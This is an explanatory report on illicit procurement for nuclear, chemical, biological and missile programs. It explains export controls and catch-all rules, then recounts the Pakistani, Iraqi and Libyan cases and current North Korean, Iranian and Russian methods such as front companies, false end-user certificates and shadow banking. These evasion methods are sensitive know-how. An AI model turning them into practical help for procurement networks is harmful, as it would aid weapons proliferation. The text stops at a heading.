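# AI assistance with illicit procurement and export-control evasion for weapons programs

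## What weapons programs must buy and what controls stand in the way

Illicit procurement is the covert purchase of foreign equipment, materials and components for a weapons program whose government cannot buy them openly. Here, a weapons program means a state effort to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that carry them. Supplier countries try to keep such programs from getting what they need through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how leave the country. The programs respond by using procurement networks of agents, companies and middlemen who buy abroad and hide the real customer. Pakistan, Iraq and Libya bought this way long before capable AI existed.

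A weapons program with good engineers and plenty of money may still need a vacuum pump that only a few foreign firms make. No licensing office would knowingly approve a sale to a weapons laboratory, so the program's buyers must find a firm that will sell, present a customer the firm will believe, produce the paperwork, pay, and bring the pump home past customs. Much of this is correspondence and form-filling in foreign languages, and large language models (AI systems that produce and analyse text) are good at both. Whether they would make the buying faster, larger or harder to detect depends on their uplift, which is researchers' term for how much more people can achieve with AI than without it, and these buyers already do this work for a living.

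### Why programs buy abroad

Weapons programs rely on ordinary precision industries, and few countries have all of them. A program that makes its own pumps, valves or machine tools may spend years learning to meet tolerances that established manufacturers meet routinely, and buying the finished equipment avoids that delay. The sellers are concentrated in advanced industrial economies. The US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* lists the American industrial base, which produces sensitive goods, as one reason the United States is so exposed.

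Most of these goods also have a large peaceful market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's plain-language summary of the law, lists categories including nuclear materials and equipment, materials processing, electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors and lasers, navigation, and marine and aerospace equipment. A vacuum pump can serve a chip factory or a uranium enrichment plant, and inspecting the pump will not reveal which, so the controls depend heavily on establishing who the customer is.

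### How a lawful export runs

A lawful sale goes through much the same steps in Europe and the United States, starting with an enquiry to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's sales staff are often the people best placed to judge whether the order suits its stated purpose. In the United States, dual-use export controls are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS guidance, if nothing about the deal looks abnormal, a firm may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. If something does look wrong, the firm must ask about the use, the user and the destination. If the answers don't settle the matter, it must drop the sale or put the facts to BIS. A firm may not avoid this duty by telling its sales staff not to discuss end use, and doing so makes its legal position worse.

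The manufacturer then classifies the product by comparing its technical specifications with the parameters on the control list. Brockmann and Héau (2025), in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe this as fairly straightforward for physical goods but often very hard for technology, where the "item" is technical data or advice. The licensing office has to be able to catch wrong classifications, whether accidental or deliberate. In most countries, staffing has not kept pace with trade. As of December 2025, few licensing offices had announced any use of AI for the task. The clearest example was South Korea's nuclear control institute, which has a system that makes a first classification of the many items that go into reactor exports.

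An exporter applying for a licence in the European Union must give complete information on the end user, the country of destination and the end use. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user or consignee and normally lasts up to two years. It also requires an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods and for what, unless the authority grants an exemption. Many countries call this statement an end-user certificate.

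The licensing office makes the central judgement. Hyuk Kim, a non-proliferation researcher, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that an authority weighs at least four things: the item's own weapons potential, its destination, the stated use and the stated user. Usually no single factor decides the case. For nuclear-related exports, American officials also ask whether the item suits the stated use, whether that use suits the customer, and whether the customer has a record of clandestine buying. Intelligence agencies contribute country assessments and specific information on diversion. European offices must check whether another member state has already refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult that state. If it does not reply within ten working days, the law presumes that it does not regard the two transactions as essentially identical, and its refusal is no longer an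 obstacle. This check also works only if officials recognise the same customer behind a new application.

The bank handling a payment sees names, sums and invoices, but not the goods. Its main legal duty in this field is to apply targeted financial sanctions, which means freezing the assets of people and entities on a sanctions list and refusing to make funds available to them. It depends a good deal on what its own customer discloses. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of a digital-asset payments company, alleging that he moved about $530 million through the US financial system while repeatedly telling banks and exchanges that his company did no business with Russia.

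A freight forwarder, the company that arranges transport, commonly files the export data as well. BIS holds forwarders responsible for what they state in those filings and forbids them, like everyone else in the chain, from proceeding with a sale they know is unlawful. Hiring a forwarder doesn't relieve the exporter of its own duties. Customs officers can then check the declaration and open the crate to inspect the goods. They can't open every crate, so they choose by risk, using information from licensing offices and intelligence services. Stopping a shipment before it reaches the program is called interdiction. US customs officers interdicted 200 military-grade radios that a Spanish national had bought for Russian government users; he pleaded guilty in June 2025.

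Controls are weaker after delivery. European exporters keep their records for five years, which helps investigators reconstruct a diversion once they suspect one. Brockmann and Héau say that authorities should ideally be able to confirm that documents are genuine even after delivery, but many still accept paper documents and may struggle to detect a forgery at any stage.

The whole chain therefore depends on statements from the buyer. Only the licensing office can check those statements against intelligence and past refusals, and it can do so only for sales submitted to it. If the goods are not on the control list and the seller believes the customer, the sale is never submitted.

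### Lists, catch-all controls and Resolution 1540

Under list-based control, an exporter needs a licence for any item that meets the listed parameters, however innocent the customer. Governments agree most of the lists among themselves. According to the European Parliament's legislative record, the EU list draws on the Australia Group (chemical and biological items), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These groups consist of supplier states. The Australia Group, for instance, has 42 participating states plus the EU, and each participant makes its own licensing decisions.

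No control list can cover everything a weapons program might use, and trying to would severely restrict ordinary trade. Catch-all controls therefore require a licence even for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a weapons use. European law distinguishes three cases. If the authority tells an exporter that unlisted goods are or may be for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles able to deliver them, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter already knows this, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. If the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion, it needs a licence only where the member state's law requires one. The same rules apply to military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

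The American version places more responsibility on the exporter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, a seller needs a licence for any item it knows will be used "directly or indirectly" in work on nuclear explosives, unless the destination is on a short list of exempt countries. The rule also covers items for nuclear facilities outside international inspection, and for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants even when inspectors have access. BIS can warn a firm that a customer poses an unacceptable risk, but the absence of a warning is no defence. A firm that goes ahead despite suspicious circumstances it could not explain may be held to have known about the end use.

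Catch-all rules cover goods missing from the control lists only if someone involved in the sale learns, or comes close to learning, who the goods are really for. A buyer who hides the real customer well can therefore get unlisted goods despite these rules. Any AI help with appearing to be an ordinary customer would matter most here.

Export controls would be of little use if buyers could turn to a country without them. UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) addresses this problem by requiring all states to deny any support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to outlaw such efforts at home. States must also run effective controls on the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of related materials, on the associated financing and transport, and on end users, and must back these controls with criminal or civil penalties. The resolution is less strict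 about control lists, which it "calls upon" states to develop "when necessary".

Resolution 1540's drafters were mainly thinking of terrorists and traffickers. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the ban in its second paragraph does not clearly cover a weapons ministry's own purchasing officer. The duty to run export controls is not limited to non-state actors, and on a plain reading it also covers sales to governments. Kim reports that some states objected during the 2004 debates that coercive measures could end up aimed at states, and he expects the objection to return as licensing offices focus more on end users.

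States implement these obligations unevenly. The US Treasury cites a finding by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, that fewer than 20% of jurisdictions showed effective controls on proliferation financing and nearly half lacked an adequate legal framework. Those figures cover financial controls rather than customs enforcement, but they suggest how uneven implementation is.

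### Goods, money and knowledge

Buyers exploit the chain using a few common methods. A front company has some real or apparent business and buys on behalf of a hidden customer. A shell company has no real business and exists to hold accounts or sign contracts. Transshipment means sending goods through a third country before they reach their real destination, and it makes good cover because it is routine in world trade. Proliferation financing means providing funds or financial services to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction or related goods.

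The US Treasury uses that last term for both paying for goods and raising revenue for a program. North Korea does a lot of the second. Prosecutors charged four North Koreans in June 2025 with getting hired as remote IT workers and then stealing over $900,000 in digital assets, and an earlier indictment describes a decade-long tobacco trade that used front companies and false documents to bring in an estimated $700 million. Neither scheme involved buying weapons components. A false identity can help someone get a job or order pumps, but employers and export compliance offices check different things. An AI system's ability to help someone pass a job interview is therefore little evidence of whether it could help get a controlled machine out of Germany.

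Much of the Treasury's record also concerns drones and conventional arms for Russia, Iran and the Houthis in Yemen, rather than weapons of mass destruction. The buying methods are similar enough to be informative about those weapons too, though drone parts are usually easier to find than specialised equipment for a nuclear program.

A weapons program needs technical knowledge as well as materials and equipment. It may understand how a centrifuge works but lack the steel to build one, or own the machines but be unable to run them. Export controls cover some of this knowledge too. In the European Union, an engineer who emails controlled technical data abroad, or describes it over the telephone, has exported it. The technical-assistance rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Procurement also requires engineering judgement when a program must decide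 whether an available part can replace one it cannot get.

Much of the policy debate about AI and these weapons has been about knowledge. Several developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of what a model could do for any user that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Whether help with buying counts depends on the exact wording. The alternative is usage monitoring, in which a developer watches how people use a deployed model to find and stop misuse by particular accounts, much as an exporter's compliance office looks for customers who are doing something wrong. Developers cannot monitor the use of open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run them out of the developer's sight.

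Six kinds of evidence bear on AI assistance with illicit procurement, and they differ in strength. Historical cases show what procurement networks managed without AI. Enforcement records show current methods, but only those of networks that got caught, and an indictment remains an allegation until a court convicts. Expert assessments are informed guesses about the future. AI developers' reports of misuse describe real attempts, but only those the companies detected and chose to publish. Controlled tests measure AI's effect most directly, but in artificial conditions. Safety frameworks and laws show what companies and governments have committed to do, but not whether they do it.

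## Pakistan, Iraq and Libya: what procurement networks achieved before AI

Pakistan, Iraq and Libya each tried to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. A plant needs thousands of them, joined in groups called cascades, and many of their parts require a precision that few factories could achieve in the 1970s and 1980s. All three governments secretly bought equipment abroad, with very different results. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Iraq was close to building a reliable centrifuge when war ended the work in 1991. Libya gave up its program in 2003, when it still had unopened crates of parts.

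Buyers for Pakistan, Iraq and Libya relied on front companies, false paperwork, substitutes or unfinished parts that fell outside the control lists, and sellers who knew the truth or avoided asking. The mix differed considerably among the three countries.

### Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry in the early 1970s. According to *Maintain Impediments* (Burr 2019), the United States had been working since 1960 with the Dutch, the British and the West Germans to keep centrifuge technology secret. Khan took secret designs home and knew which European firms made which parts, so Pakistan's buyers could go straight to companies that already knew how to make them.

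In a 1999 interview quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, Khan said that his program bought mainly through offshore front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore. These firms bought the equipment and passed it on for 15 to 25 percent above the original price, which was cheap for a government set on building a bomb.

Pakistan exposed its procurement effort by buying inverters, devices that supply electric motors with current at a controlled frequency and are also used in ordinary factories. Nonproarchive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), a summary of a British government file, reports that Pakistan bought some in 1977 from Emerson Electric, an American firm with operations in Britain, and then tried to buy more. Nonproarchive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a 1978 file about a £1.25 million contract for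 12 large inverters, which Emerson refused to abandon. A Member of Parliament had already warned the Department of Trade about the contract. The wording of the specifications suggested a nuclear use, but officials were still trying to establish whether British export controls covered inverters, and if they did not, the buyers had no need to forge papers.

The United States also found out late. The CIA and the State Department realised only in 1978 that Pakistan was quickly building a centrifuge plant with dual-use technology acquired by Khan's network, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. That November, Britain and the United States sent coordinated demarches (formal diplomatic protests) to the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes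 the target as "gray area" technology. By 1981 the United States had issued 300 such protests to nuclear exporters, according to The Hindu's *U.S. and Britain tried to prevent Pak. from going nuclear*. The stated aim was only to "delay" the program.

Judgements of this campaign differ. In *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, an internal review for the US arms control agency, Williamson (1981) credited the protests with preventing shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland. The National Security Archive considers the British protest of November 1978 "too little, too late", and quotes a CIA warning report from the next month, in which the agency judged that the best efforts so far had not been enough. Both assessments can be right, because a protest can stop a shipment even if the buyer already has most of what he needs.

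Politics also helped the buyers. In November 1979, an American ambassador asked senior British, French, Dutch and West German officials for a tougher line and found "little enthusiasm", Rediff (2010) reported from declassified papers. Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts that US intelligence detected an increase in Pakistan's clandestine buying in 1982, and that President Reagan sent a former deputy director of the CIA to confront Pakistan's ruler in secret. The Americans had their own reasons for restraint, since publicity might have cost Pakistan its American aid and they needed Pakistan for the covert war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

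Khan's network then went from buying to selling. It kept stock in Dubai and commissioned parts from workshops in other countries. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the International Atomic Energy Agency's last full account of Libya's program, lists 13 countries where firms or other organizations made or shipped goods for Libya through the network, including Germany, Switzerland, South Africa, Turkey and Malaysia.

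The Malaysian supplier was Scomi Precision Engineering, which opened a factory in 2001 and took an order for components from a customer in Dubai. In 2004 Malaysian police announced that B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman in Khan's circle, had confessed to helping Khan sell to Iran and Libya. Scomi's officials said Tahir had told them the parts were for the oil and gas industry, which he reportedly disputed. The US government sanctioned the parent group's chief executive in 2009 and lifted the sanctions in 2011. The public record does not settle whether the firm was deceived or complicit, a distinction that matters for preventing similar orders.

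In October 2003 authorities in Italy seized centrifuge components bound for Libya aboard the cargo ship BBC China. Another container of advanced parts on the same ship escaped attention, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy and research group, though American officials later presented the seizure as an intelligence triumph. The missed container reached Libya in March 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). By then Libya had renounced its program, and Libya itself reported the container.

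### Iraq

Iraq bought on a far larger scale, using oil money and the resources of the state. In *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq, counted more than 200 foreign suppliers of major technology, equipment and materials between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled the transactions, and dozens of transshipment companies moved the goods. These figures cover chemical and biological weapons and missiles, but not the nuclear program.

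For years Iraq needed little deception to buy what its weapons programs required. It opened bank accounts, signed contracts and left suppliers to ship the goods to its border, because no international controls yet covered dual-use chemical and biological items or missile technology. Controls followed after UN investigators found in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. Several governments began licensing the chemicals needed to make them, the Australia Group formed in 1985, and seven states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Iraq acknowledged that these measures hurt its programs. Its chemical program ran short of ingredients and equipment, its biological program failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated plant, and its missile projects slowed.

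Iraq then built a procurement network, which it had not needed before. The state oil-refining organisation signed contracts for the chemical program, and the ministries of agriculture and health bought laboratory equipment for the biological one. Brokers supplied end-user certificates from third countries where they had offices, and freight handlers sent the goods through several ports to a neighbouring country. Buyers also moved their orders to countries with weak export controls and stockpiled against future shortages. Each extra link needed its own bank accounts and raised the price. Even so, Iraq bought over 1,000 tons of chemical ingredients this way, including several hundred tons of one chemical from one supplier on a false end-user certificate.

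Substitution mattered most when purchasing failed. Iraq could not import what it wanted for its biological weapons, so it mostly used equipment that its civilian facilities had already acquired for legitimate purposes. It made some of the agents in a vaccine plant that a foreign contractor had built.

Iraq had trusted agents abroad for its nuclear program. One of them, the expatriate businessman Anees Wadi, set up front companies across Europe that he could name as end users. *Roy Ricks*, a SourceWatch wiki page that cites Iraq's declaration to the IAEA, reports that Wadi's British firm bought 75 items for uranium enrichment for about £1.25 million.

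#### Matrix Churchill

In October 1987 Iraq went further and bought a manufacturer, Matrix Churchill, a leading British maker of computer-controlled machine tools that was in serious financial trouble. According to ISIS's *Matrix Churchill Group*, which draws on a British public inquiry and on company papers seized in the United States, an Iraqi front company held 89 percent of the firm that made the purchase, and four of Matrix Churchill's own directors held the rest. The new chairman, Safa al-Habobi, ran Iraq's secret military buying. The company told the public and Western governments that a group of European and Middle Eastern investors had rescued it. King's College London's *The case of MCS Technologies* (2015) describes buying foreign factories as a method that Iraq used in the 1980s and that Iran was not known to have copied.

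Because Iraq owned Matrix Churchill, the firm's sales staff did not scrutinize Iraq's orders. The firm still needed export licences, so it gave the licensing office false civilian end uses. Through 1989 and early 1990 it also made more than 600 centrifuge parts from Iraqi drawings, machining some from rough forgings made in Yugoslavia. Iraq accounted for more than £10 million of the firm's £40 million turnover in 1989.

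False paperwork only partly explains the licences, because two senior Matrix Churchill officials were informing British intelligence about Iraq's projects. The government approved most of the sales anyway. ISIS lists several reasons, including the wish to protect those sources, fear of losing Iraqi business to European competitors, a poor understanding of how far Iraq's nuclear work had advanced, and ineptitude. Prosecutors later charged company officials with deceiving the licensing authorities and had convincing evidence. The case still collapsed in November 1992, after the defence showed that the government had known the exports' true purpose and had encouraged them.

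American licensing was no better. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study of US exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990, describes two sales of machine tools and lasers, together worth $1.4 million, that officials approved in early 1988. The buyer was a procurement agent for Iraq's Scud missile program. It declared the purpose as general military repair and listed "rocketcases" among the examples. No one had forged anything, and officials could have spotted the link to rockets by reading the application.

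#### German experts

Iraq's most valuable purchase in Germany was the expertise of people such as Bruno Stemmler and Karl Heinz Schaab, who had both worked on centrifuges at the engineering company MAN. ISIS's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes Schaab's dealings with Iraq from 1989, when his small company was short of good work. Iraq first gave him a contract worth about 500,000 Deutsche Marks to make armour plating for cars. He did make the plating, but the contract also gave him a plausible reason for doing business with Baghdad. An Iraqi front company opened letters of credit for him totalling roughly a million marks. He later supplied centrifuge parts, test equipment and advice, and sold Iraq classified documents.

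The German police questioned several of the men for a day in July 1989, mainly about export applications, and let them go without charge. The business carried on. Years later, after Iraq had revealed the extent of Schaab's help, a court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to five years. He served no more time, because the court gave him triple credit for 15 months in a Brazilian jail. The judges found that the documents alone would not have taught Iraq how to develop and manufacture a centrifuge. A German defence lawyer who represented Schaab and two other suppliers' managers wrote, in an account published by ISIS, that most of the criminal proceedings against suppliers ended in dismissal.

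German components also went to Iraq in bulk. Acamedia summarises a case in which the defendants sent eight shipments of motor components between January and May 1990. One expert witness thought these were enough for 10,000 centrifuges, at a time when Iraq was still testing single machines.

#### The detonator sting

In late summer 1988 Jerold Kowalsky, president of a small California electronics firm, received an Iraqi order for capacitors, which store electrical energy and release it quickly. Iraq had been a customer for years, but these specifications fitted only a nuclear detonator. Kowalsky called US Customs and the CIA and agreed to keep dealing with the buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fishy Order From Iraq Put Sting in Operation* (1990), which draws on the indictment and an interview. The order was for 85 capacitors, 40 of them for warheads, at a total price of $10,490.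 Iraqi agents first said the capacitors were for lasers, then for aerospace. The London middleman's export director suggested mislabelling the carton, according to the indictment. British officers seized the capacitors at Heathrow in March 1990 as handlers loaded them onto a plane for Baghdad.

A British court jailed the middleman's managing director for five years in June 1991. His lawyers then told the Court of Appeal that UN inspections in Iraq indicated that the capacitors had no place in its nuclear program, according to The Independent. The court cleared both company directors, Connett reported in the same newspaper. The sting is good evidence that an attentive manufacturer can recognise a suspicious order, but much weaker evidence of what Iraq needed for its bomb.

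#### What inspectors found

By the end of 1992, inspectors had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools in Iraq and tied 50 of them to the missile program. Few if any had been used in the centrifuge program, though inspectors later judged that several would be useful if Iraq restarted it. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) reports that Iraq never produced significant amounts of enriched uranium. Iraq ran single centrifuges for many months in 1990, and inspectors believed that by early 1991 its team was close to being able to build and operate one with confidence.

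UN inspectors also found that purchases leave a lot of evidence in banks, on packing crates, and with suppliers and freight companies abroad. In one case they traced a supplier from original packaging and obtained its sales figures for bacterial growth media. They used the figures to press Iraq, which admitted parts of its offensive biological weapons program in 1995.

### Libya

Libya is the closest thing to a test of whether a state can buy a ready-made centrifuge program. It had money and a willing supplier but very little industry of its own. The IAEA could study the result closely because Libya renounced the program in December 2003 and then opened it to inspectors.

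Khan made his first offer to Libya in January 1984. A senior Libyan official turned him down, judging that the country lacked the necessary people and industry. A foreign expert was meanwhile helping Libyan technicians develop their own centrifuge, but they had no working machine when he left in 1992. Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and reached an agreement with him by 1991. It received some drawings and components but no complete centrifuges, and its officials felt they had overpaid. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo in 1992. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it.

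Libya's serious buying began in 1995. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges of a basic design called L-1 and most of the components for another 200. Libya completed its first successful test of a single machine in October 2000, then began building cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete when it moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. By then Libya had ordered 5,000 centrifuges of the more advanced L-2 design and later doubled the order to 10,000. Components arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but without any of the rotating parts. In January 2004 inspectors found the components still in their boxes.

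The supporting purchases had similar results. In the mid-1980s, Libya had bought a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary. The plant arrived in modules without instructions for assembly or operation, and most of the modules sat in storage until 1998. Libya never processed uranium in the plant, which also lacked the section for making the gas used in centrifuges. The network agreed to supply 20 tonnes of that gas but delivered about two.

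In 1986 engineers at a European company designed four nuclear facilities for a customer whose identity they did not know. Their employer had told them that the work was secret and the buildings should suit a hot, dry climate. In 2002 Libya obtained laboratory samples of uranium compounds in bottles mostly labeled as other chemicals.

In its 2004 report the IAEA called the network "of decisive importance" to Libya's program, and Libya probably would not have had one without it. But Libya did not learn how to use what it bought. Foreign experts trained Libyans in welding, quality control, machining and other skills at sites on several continents, but Libya said nobody gave them practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. The IAEA records successful tests of single machines, so Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst, went a little too far when he told the Los Angeles Times (2008)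 that the Libyans "weren't able to even get the centrifuges that they bought working".

The L-1 machines are a better test of Libya's skill than the L-2 order. Libya never received the rotating parts for the L-2s, so even an excellent team could not have run them. It had 20 L-1s already assembled, but still took about three years to run one successfully and never finished a cascade. Skilled staff could surely have gone faster, but secrecy and moving the equipment also accounted for some of the three years.

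### How much of the delay came from buying

By the IAEA's dates, almost 20 years passed between Khan's offer and Libya's renunciation. The embargo and the wait for the first delivery, from 1992 to 1997, account for about five of those years, or a quarter. Adding the wait for L-2 machines, from late 2000 to the end of 2003, brings the total to about eight years, or two-fifths. This is a generous estimate of the delay caused by procurement, because Libya was also struggling with its L-1 cascades during the same period, and the embargo was as much a political event as an obstacle to buying. The rest of the time went to engineering, changes of priority and a shortage of people.

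Iraq's centrifuge team lost far less time to procurement problems. Its German suppliers were late with components and test equipment in 1989, and one Iraqi official begged Schaab to sign a delivery schedule, saying that his superiors would otherwise cut off his head. The delay seems to have lasted months, and part of it came from a German company's own trouble making the rotors. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 did much more damage, because it led to the embargo and then the bombing. Export controls did, however, delay Iraq's chemical and biological programs in the late 1980s.

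Pakistan is the hardest to judge. Williamson could list shipments that the protests had stopped, but a buyer who loses a shipment may order again elsewhere, and the renewed buying of 1982 suggests that Pakistan did. The obstacles did not stop Pakistan, but they could have delayed it by a few months or several years.

Accounts differ on which factors besides procurement mattered most in Iraq and Libya. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who worked from archives and interviews in both countries, argues that state capacity, a government's ability to organise and manage such a project, largely decided the outcome. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* summarises her account as showing that Iraq "almost managed it" while Libya "did not come close". Her *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* adds that personalist dictators, who dominate decisions at the expense of state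 institutions, are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and less likely to get them. A reviewer of her book in The New York Review of Books puts more weight on motive. He had long believed that both countries had the means to pursue a bomb, but that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi were ambivalent about it and cared more about preserving their regimes' ideology.

If capacity was the limit, faster purchasing would have helped Iraq, which could absorb what it bought, but in Libya it would mostly have left more equipment sitting in warehouses. If the leaders' commitment was the limit, faster purchasing might not have changed much in either country. Libya's record fits the capacity explanation better, since a Libyan official rejected Khan's first offer for lack of people. Gaddafi's wavering could still explain some of the idle years.

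### Limits of the case histories

Three cases are a small sample. ISIS's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2002) counted over a dozen countries that had bought illicitly for nuclear programs or were suspected of it. Pakistan, Iraq and Libya are also among the best documented, for reasons that have little to do with how typical they were. Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, Libya confessed, and Pakistan's buying appears in diplomatic cables that governments later declassified. Any network that was never discovered would be missing from the literature, so the known cases probably make buyers look clumsier than they were.

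Knowledge of even the documented cases depends on what the participants chose to disclose. Libya first said its dealings with Khan began in 1995, but admitted contacts going back to 1984 after members of the network contradicted it in 2007. Unlike Iraq and Libya, Pakistan has never opened its program to inspectors, so outsiders know about its purchases mainly from the governments that were trying to stop them.

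The setting has also changed. Iraq's buyers negotiated by telex and fax, and many of the controls they evaded were new or full of gaps. Their methods worked against licensing offices that sometimes knew the truth and approved the sale anyway. More recent evidence is needed to judge how well such methods work against present-day screening.

Some procurement tasks were already cheap without AI. Khan's intermediaries charged up to a quarter of the purchase price, and Iraq could find a broker for almost any certificate it needed. Paperwork, the task best suited to language models, seldom held back these three programs. It was harder to find manufacturers able and willing to make the parts, and people at home who could get them running.

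## How North Korea, Iran and Russia obtain parts today

North Korea, Iran and Russia face much closer screening when they buy parts than A. Q. Khan's agents did in the 1970s. Catch-all rules now cover goods that are not on the control lists, banks check names against sanctions lists, and anyone can search many company registers online. The three governments still obtain much of what they want, mostly by methods similar to those Iraq's buyers used. The main changes are how they pay and who will sell to them openly.

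Recent public cases rarely describe a purchase for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, so they are better evidence of how procurement networks operate than of which parts a nuclear program struggles to get.

### Who watches the buyers

The main public record on North Korea from 2009 to 2024 came from the UN Panel of Experts, eight specialists who investigated breaches of Security Council sanctions. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, Arnold (2026) credits the Panel with documenting hundreds of successful evasions. Arnold served on the Panel from 2019 to 2021, and the US State Department funded his study.

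The UN Panel of Experts could ask governments and companies for records but could not make them answer. Its annual report in *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2018) gives several examples. When the Panel asked about a $6 million military contract between a Mozambican company and a North Korean one, it received only one undated invoice, though a new government in Mozambique later cooperated. China had not replied to a letter about the middlemen in a 2014 drone purchase when the Panel finished its report. Hackers also targeted the Panel's emails, and Microsoft attributed one attack to a group associated with a state.

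In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, and the Panel soon disbanded. Russia was by then importing North Korean missiles and shells, which the Panel would have investigated. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which a group of governments set up outside the UN, has taken over the reporting. Its first report, in May 2025, described how North Korea and Russia moved arms through networks that used front companies. Its second, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and remote IT workers.

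Foreign port calls by sanctioned ships linked to North Korea rose from four in 2019 to 25 in 2025, although the fleet barely grew, according to research covered in Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*. The researchers also counted 91 suspected ship-to-ship transfers at sea in 2025, the most in 11 years. They say the loss of UN oversight weakened enforcement, but comparing 2019 with 2025 doesn't show how much of the rise in port calls came after that oversight ended.

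The US Treasury's 2026 assessment covers all three countries and draws heavily on American indictments, guilty pleas and sanctions decisions up to January 2026. These are not equally strong evidence, since the Treasury can sanction a company without a trial. UN sanctions on Iran resumed in September 2025, and the Treasury advises firms to expect Iran to use front companies more as a result.

### Middlemen, hidden owners, payments and ships

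In June 2025 the Financial Action Task Force published its first study of proliferation financing schemes in 17 years, with contributions from more than 20 jurisdictions. The study identifies North Korea, Iran and Russia as the main actors and groups their schemes under four headings: enlisting middlemen, hiding who owns a company, using digital assets and other technologies, and exploiting shipping. Most cases combine two or more of these methods.

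Middlemen can keep a scheme going for years. American prosecutors allege that four Chinese nationals sent US-made electronics to Iran from 2007 until at least 2020. The manufacturers believed they were selling to customers in China, but the parts went to companies tied to Iran's defence ministry and its Revolutionary Guards. In an August 2024 RUSI study of North Korean procurement, Daniel Salisbury similarly concluded that North Korea had used agents abroad, intermediaries in third countries and deceptive practices to fool firms that were trying to comply with export controls.

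Some middlemen work in the supplier country. Shenghua Wen, a Chinese national in the United States, bought a Houston firearms business with money that one of his North Korean contacts sent through intermediaries. In 2023 he shipped at least three containers of firearms from California and declared one load as a refrigerator. North Korean officials wired him about $2 million in all. In August 2025 a court sentenced him to 96 months in prison.

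Hiding a company's real owner works especially well if someone inside the industry helps. In December 2024 prosecutors charged a dual US-Iranian national who worked for American microelectronics firms and the director of an Iranian company that made navigation systems for the Revolutionary Guards' drones. One of those drones had killed three US service members that January. The two men allegedly set up a Swiss firm that contracted with US manufacturers for semiconductors and navigation components. Iraq also relied on people who already knew the trade in the 1980s.

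Other disguises are crude. Prosecutors alleged in April 2025 that Iranian buyers posed as representatives of companies in the United Arab Emirates and Belgium, and wrote from an email address that misspelled the Emirati company's name. The founder of the digital-asset company charged in June 2025 allegedly hid his Russian customers by digitally blanking out their names on invoices.

Iran moves most of its money through what the Treasury calls shadow banking. Exchange houses in Iran control front companies abroad, which turn the proceeds of oil sales into usable foreign currency. Some of these companies also buy weapons components. In October 2025 the Treasury's financial intelligence unit reported that suspected Iranian shell companies had sent about $4.2 billion, 89 percent of it from accounts that Hong Kong firms operated in China. Iran also uses digital assets, but the known sums in procurement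 cases are much smaller. In the Swiss case, American authorities sought forfeiture of about $585,000 in cryptocurrency linked to the Iranian director or his company.

The goods must then be shipped, and everyone in the shipping chain has a chance to notice something wrong. In late 2024 a bulk carrier was taking sensitive machinery to Iran's defence industry. According to the Treasury, the ship's Hong Kong owner prepared to falsify the paperwork to hide the Iranian customers. The Singapore charterer knew it was responsible for checking the shippers and recipients against sanctions lists. North Korea prefers to own the ships, and Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* cites the UN Panel's count of more than 30 tankers and cargo ships that the country acquired between 2020 and 2022, typically through several brokers and companies with little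 online presence.

### How investigators find a network

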